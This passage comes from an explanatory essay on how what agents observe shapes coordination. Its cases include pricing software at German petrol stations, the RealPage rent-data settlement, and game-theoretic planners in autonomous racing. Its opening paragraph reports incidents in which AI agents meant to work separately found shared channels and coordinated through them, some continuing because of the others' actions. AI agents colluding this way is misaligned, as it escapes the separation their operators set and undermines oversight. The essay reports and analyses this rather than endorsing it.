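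An operator may also be wrong about what its agents can see. In incidents that came to light in 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately found shared channels and used them to coordinate, and some treated the others' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strongly this influenced them, because agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already misbehaving.

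There was no comparison group of the same agents doing the same work without a channel. The agents also found the channel during the run, which changed the information structure, so neither the equilibrium without communication nor the one with it would describe the whole episode.

### Agents with different owners

Agents with different owners have different costs, so what they see can change their incentives as well as how well they coordinate. Suppose two people's agents spend from one household budget. Each sees the balance, which is the feedback structure, and can work out the other's spending by subtraction. Each knows that the other may spend whatever it leaves, so both have a reason to spend more than they would if the other's purchases were fixed in advance. A shared shopping cart or document reveals more than a balance does, because it shows what the other agent did and sometimes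 why.

*Worse Together* simulated settings of this kind, but evidence from real use is scarce. Reid and colleagues do not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents. An outside observer would also need to know what each owner had told their agent to do, because the same purchases could be an equilibrium under one set of instructions and a mistake under another.

There is better evidence on pricing software, because many prices are public and lawsuits have revealed how some of the software works.

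### Petrol stations that can see every price

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report their prices in near real time, as *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* explains. The reports are public, so every station can see its rivals' prices almost immediately, but not their sales or costs. In the terms of the earlier sections, this is a repeated game in which the players see each other's actions.

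Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe how they identified the likely users by looking for sudden changes in four habits:

- how often a station changed its price in a day
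- how quickly it responded to rivals
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to the weather

A station counted as a user of the software if its largest changes in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in summer 2017, when the software was arriving.

Stations that choose to buy software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect profits. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters encouraged and perhaps subsidised adoption. By this method, the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent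 higher than in markets where none did.

Stations without competitors saw no such gain. Better demand prediction alone should have helped them too, so the gain elsewhere probably came from softer competition. Once every station in a small market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A similar response supports high prices in the earlier example of a market where the price adjusts slowly, because a firm gains less from expanding if its rival expands too.

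However, the study does not measure the effect of being able to see rivals' prices, because every station could see them both before and after 2017. The software changed how quickly and consistently stations acted on what they saw. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which faster responses make cooperation easier when players observe each other perfectly.

The estimates also depend on brands having changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the industry knows which stations used the same supplier's software. This matters because two independent programs that watch public prices are players in a game, while one program that sets prices for both stations may be closer to a single decision maker.

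A newer rule limits how stations can act on this information. Since 1 April 2026, they may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. Before that, prices changed up to 22 times a day on average. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* summarises an early study that found retail margins rose by 6 cents a litre, based on a 14-day window around the change. The study does not separate stations with pricing software from those without.

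Such a rise can happen without collusion. At noon each station has to choose its price before seeing what the others choose. A station that starts too high can cut its price a minute later, but one that starts too low can't raise it until the next day, so every station has a reason to start high.

### Rents and rivals' private data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and governments accused it of helping competing landlords raise rents together, partly by using data the landlords kept from the public. The recommendation each landlord received already took its rivals' records into account, so the landlord did not need to see them. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to the local station WSOC-TV.

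The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The settlement is meant to stop RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for the data the software uses to recommend a rent and the data RealPage uses to train its models.

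| Data | Recommending a rent | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public asking rents, discounts and vacancies | Allowed | Allowed |
| Other landlords' non-public records | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |

The main exception covers properties with less than two years of their own records. If the owner has no comparable property, the software may use another owner's data, but only from outside the metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing owners within that area. The software may use other landlords' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer, and no model may use their data to learn local effects at a finer level than a state.

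The distinction between training and recommending matches the one in game theory between knowing a game's equations and observing its play. A model trained on old leases learns how tenants respond to rents, which corresponds to the equations. Current leases show how full a rival's buildings are and what its tenants really pay, which corresponds to the state and the rival's actions. The earlier sections took the equations as known from the start and dealt with what players observe during play. The ban on using rivals' current records is therefore the part of the settlement that most directly changes the information structure.

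The new structure is closest to imperfect monitoring because the software can still see advertised rents and discounts, but not the terms that a rival's tenants sign. It may also still use information about a rival's property that a landlord enters into it. RealPage is not allowed to train on this information or pass it to other landlords, but the judgment's definitions exclude it, so the ban on using non-public data for recommendations does not seem to apply.

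If landlords rely on data about their rivals to catch anyone who undercuts, making that data less accurate should generally make collusion harder. The earlier exception, in which cartels gain by hiding their data, applied to firms that each had a home market, whereas landlords in one city often compete for the same tenants. But a later fall in rents would not show how much the data mattered, because the settlement changes several other things too. If the software caps how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the cap must be the same for rises and falls. Landlords who want the software to accept recommendations automatically must set their own limits, and RealPage must not host discussions of pricing strategy among its customers.

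The settlement also lets the government inspect the software's code, which rival landlords cannot do. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could go further and test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, to find any that punish price cuts. As with the programs that read each other's code, such a test works only if the program cannot distinguish it from a real market.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four, and RealPage admits no wrongdoing. In October a court approved separate settlements with renters, worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

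Other cases against RealPage continue. A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

European regulators have also restricted what companies reveal about their future prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which container shipping companies publicly announced price rises that they were not bound to carry out. The European Commission made them stop publishing such intentions but did not fine them. The announcements had given rivals information about plans that they could not have learned from current prices.

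Rules like these help less when agents coordinate through prices that customers also need to see. In *Agentic AI*, written for the law firm Linklaters, Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may learn to keep prices high by watching and responding to each other. But similar conduct without an agreement is not in itself unlawful.

### Cars that see positions but not plans

Cars and mobile robots can measure each other's positions and speeds, but not each other's plans. Apart from sensor errors and blocked views, this is the feedback structure. Many planners that use game theory compute an open-loop equilibrium anyway.

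*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the planners by this assumption. Those that improve each car's path in turn, or solve the first-order conditions for all the cars at once, find open-loop equilibria. Dynamic programming over a grid of possible states finds feedback equilibria, but quickly becomes too slow as the number of cars grows. The iLQGames method can find either kind by repeatedly solving LQ approximations of the game. Real cars in head-to-head races at the Indy Autonomous Challenge have used planners that predicted the rival's path and then planned around it, as if the rival would not react. These planners found neither kind of equilibrium.

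In practice, a car with an open-loop planner follows only the first step of its plan, then observes the new positions and plans again. This lets it respond to surprises, but it still plans each time as if the other car will stick to a fixed path.

The backlog game shows what difference this makes. Two agents who constantly re-solve the open-loop problem each work at 0.707 times the current backlog, while two who solve the feedback problem each work at 0.577 times. All of them watch the queue and differ only in what their planners assume. If agent $i$ works at $k_i$ times the backlog, agent 1's loss is $(1+k_1^2)/(2(k_1+k_2))$, which gives these results, with agent 1's loss first in each pair:

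| | Agent 2 plans open-loop | Agent 2 plans feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plans open-loop** | 0.530, 0.530 | 0.584, 0.519 |
| **Agent 1 plans feedback** | 0.519, 0.584 | 0.577, 0.577 |

Each owner does better with a feedback planner whatever the other chooses, but both do worse when both choose one than when neither does. This makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the earlier choice of whether to have access to the queue. The difference arises because an agent that re-plans has not committed to anything.

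Some solvers find an open-loop path and then add a rule for correcting departures from it. In *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, Di and Lamperski (2020) build such a rule and argue that the path of a feedback equilibrium must be an open-loop equilibrium. The backlog game showed that this is not true in general. The corrections help agents respond to surprises, but they change the incentives that made the original path an equilibrium.

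Rowold and colleagues simulated what happens when cars with different planners meet. A faster car tries to pass a slower one on a straight track, the slower car tries to delay it, and both re-plan throughout. The researchers ran each pairing 260 times with equal penalties for coming too close, and again with a penalty ten times as high for the trailing car. The table shows the average time to pass and the share of runs that ended in a collision.

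| Leading car | Trailing car | Equal penalties | Trailing car's penalty ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Open-loop | 7.86 s, 0% | 8.67 s, 0% |
| Feedback | Feedback | 7.14 s, 0% | 11.28 s, 0% |
| Open-loop | Feedback | 7.20 s, 10.55% | 9.70 s, 0.39% |
| Feedback | Open-loop | 7.62 s, 1.94% | 10.94 s, 0% |
| Predicts, then plans | Predicts, then plans | 8.20 s, 10.77% | 9.30 s, 12.74% |

Cars with the same game-theoretic planner never collided, because each behaved as the other's planner predicted. When an open-loop car met a feedback car and both had equal penalties, collisions were more common with the open-loop car in front (10.55 per cent) than with the feedback car in front (1.94 per cent). A likely reason is that the trailing feedback car assumed the leader would make room, while the open-loop leader assumed the trailing car would keep to a fixed path. With the open-loop car in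 front, the pair collided about as often as two cars that did not use game theory.

In the second set of runs, a leader with a feedback planner could block a trailing car that had more to lose from a collision and count on it to brake. This was less safe when the trailing car only predicted the leader's path. The leader delayed that car for 14.42 seconds on average, but 6.72 per cent of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.39 per cent when the leader planned open-loop.

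All the cars with game-theoretic planners had access to their rival's penalties, which a real car would have to estimate from how the other drives. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) simulates a car that plans more aggressively than usual against one that wrongly assumes both plan in the standard way, and argues that the aggressive car gains. Two cars from different manufacturers would face both problems, since neither could observe the other's penalties or type of planner.
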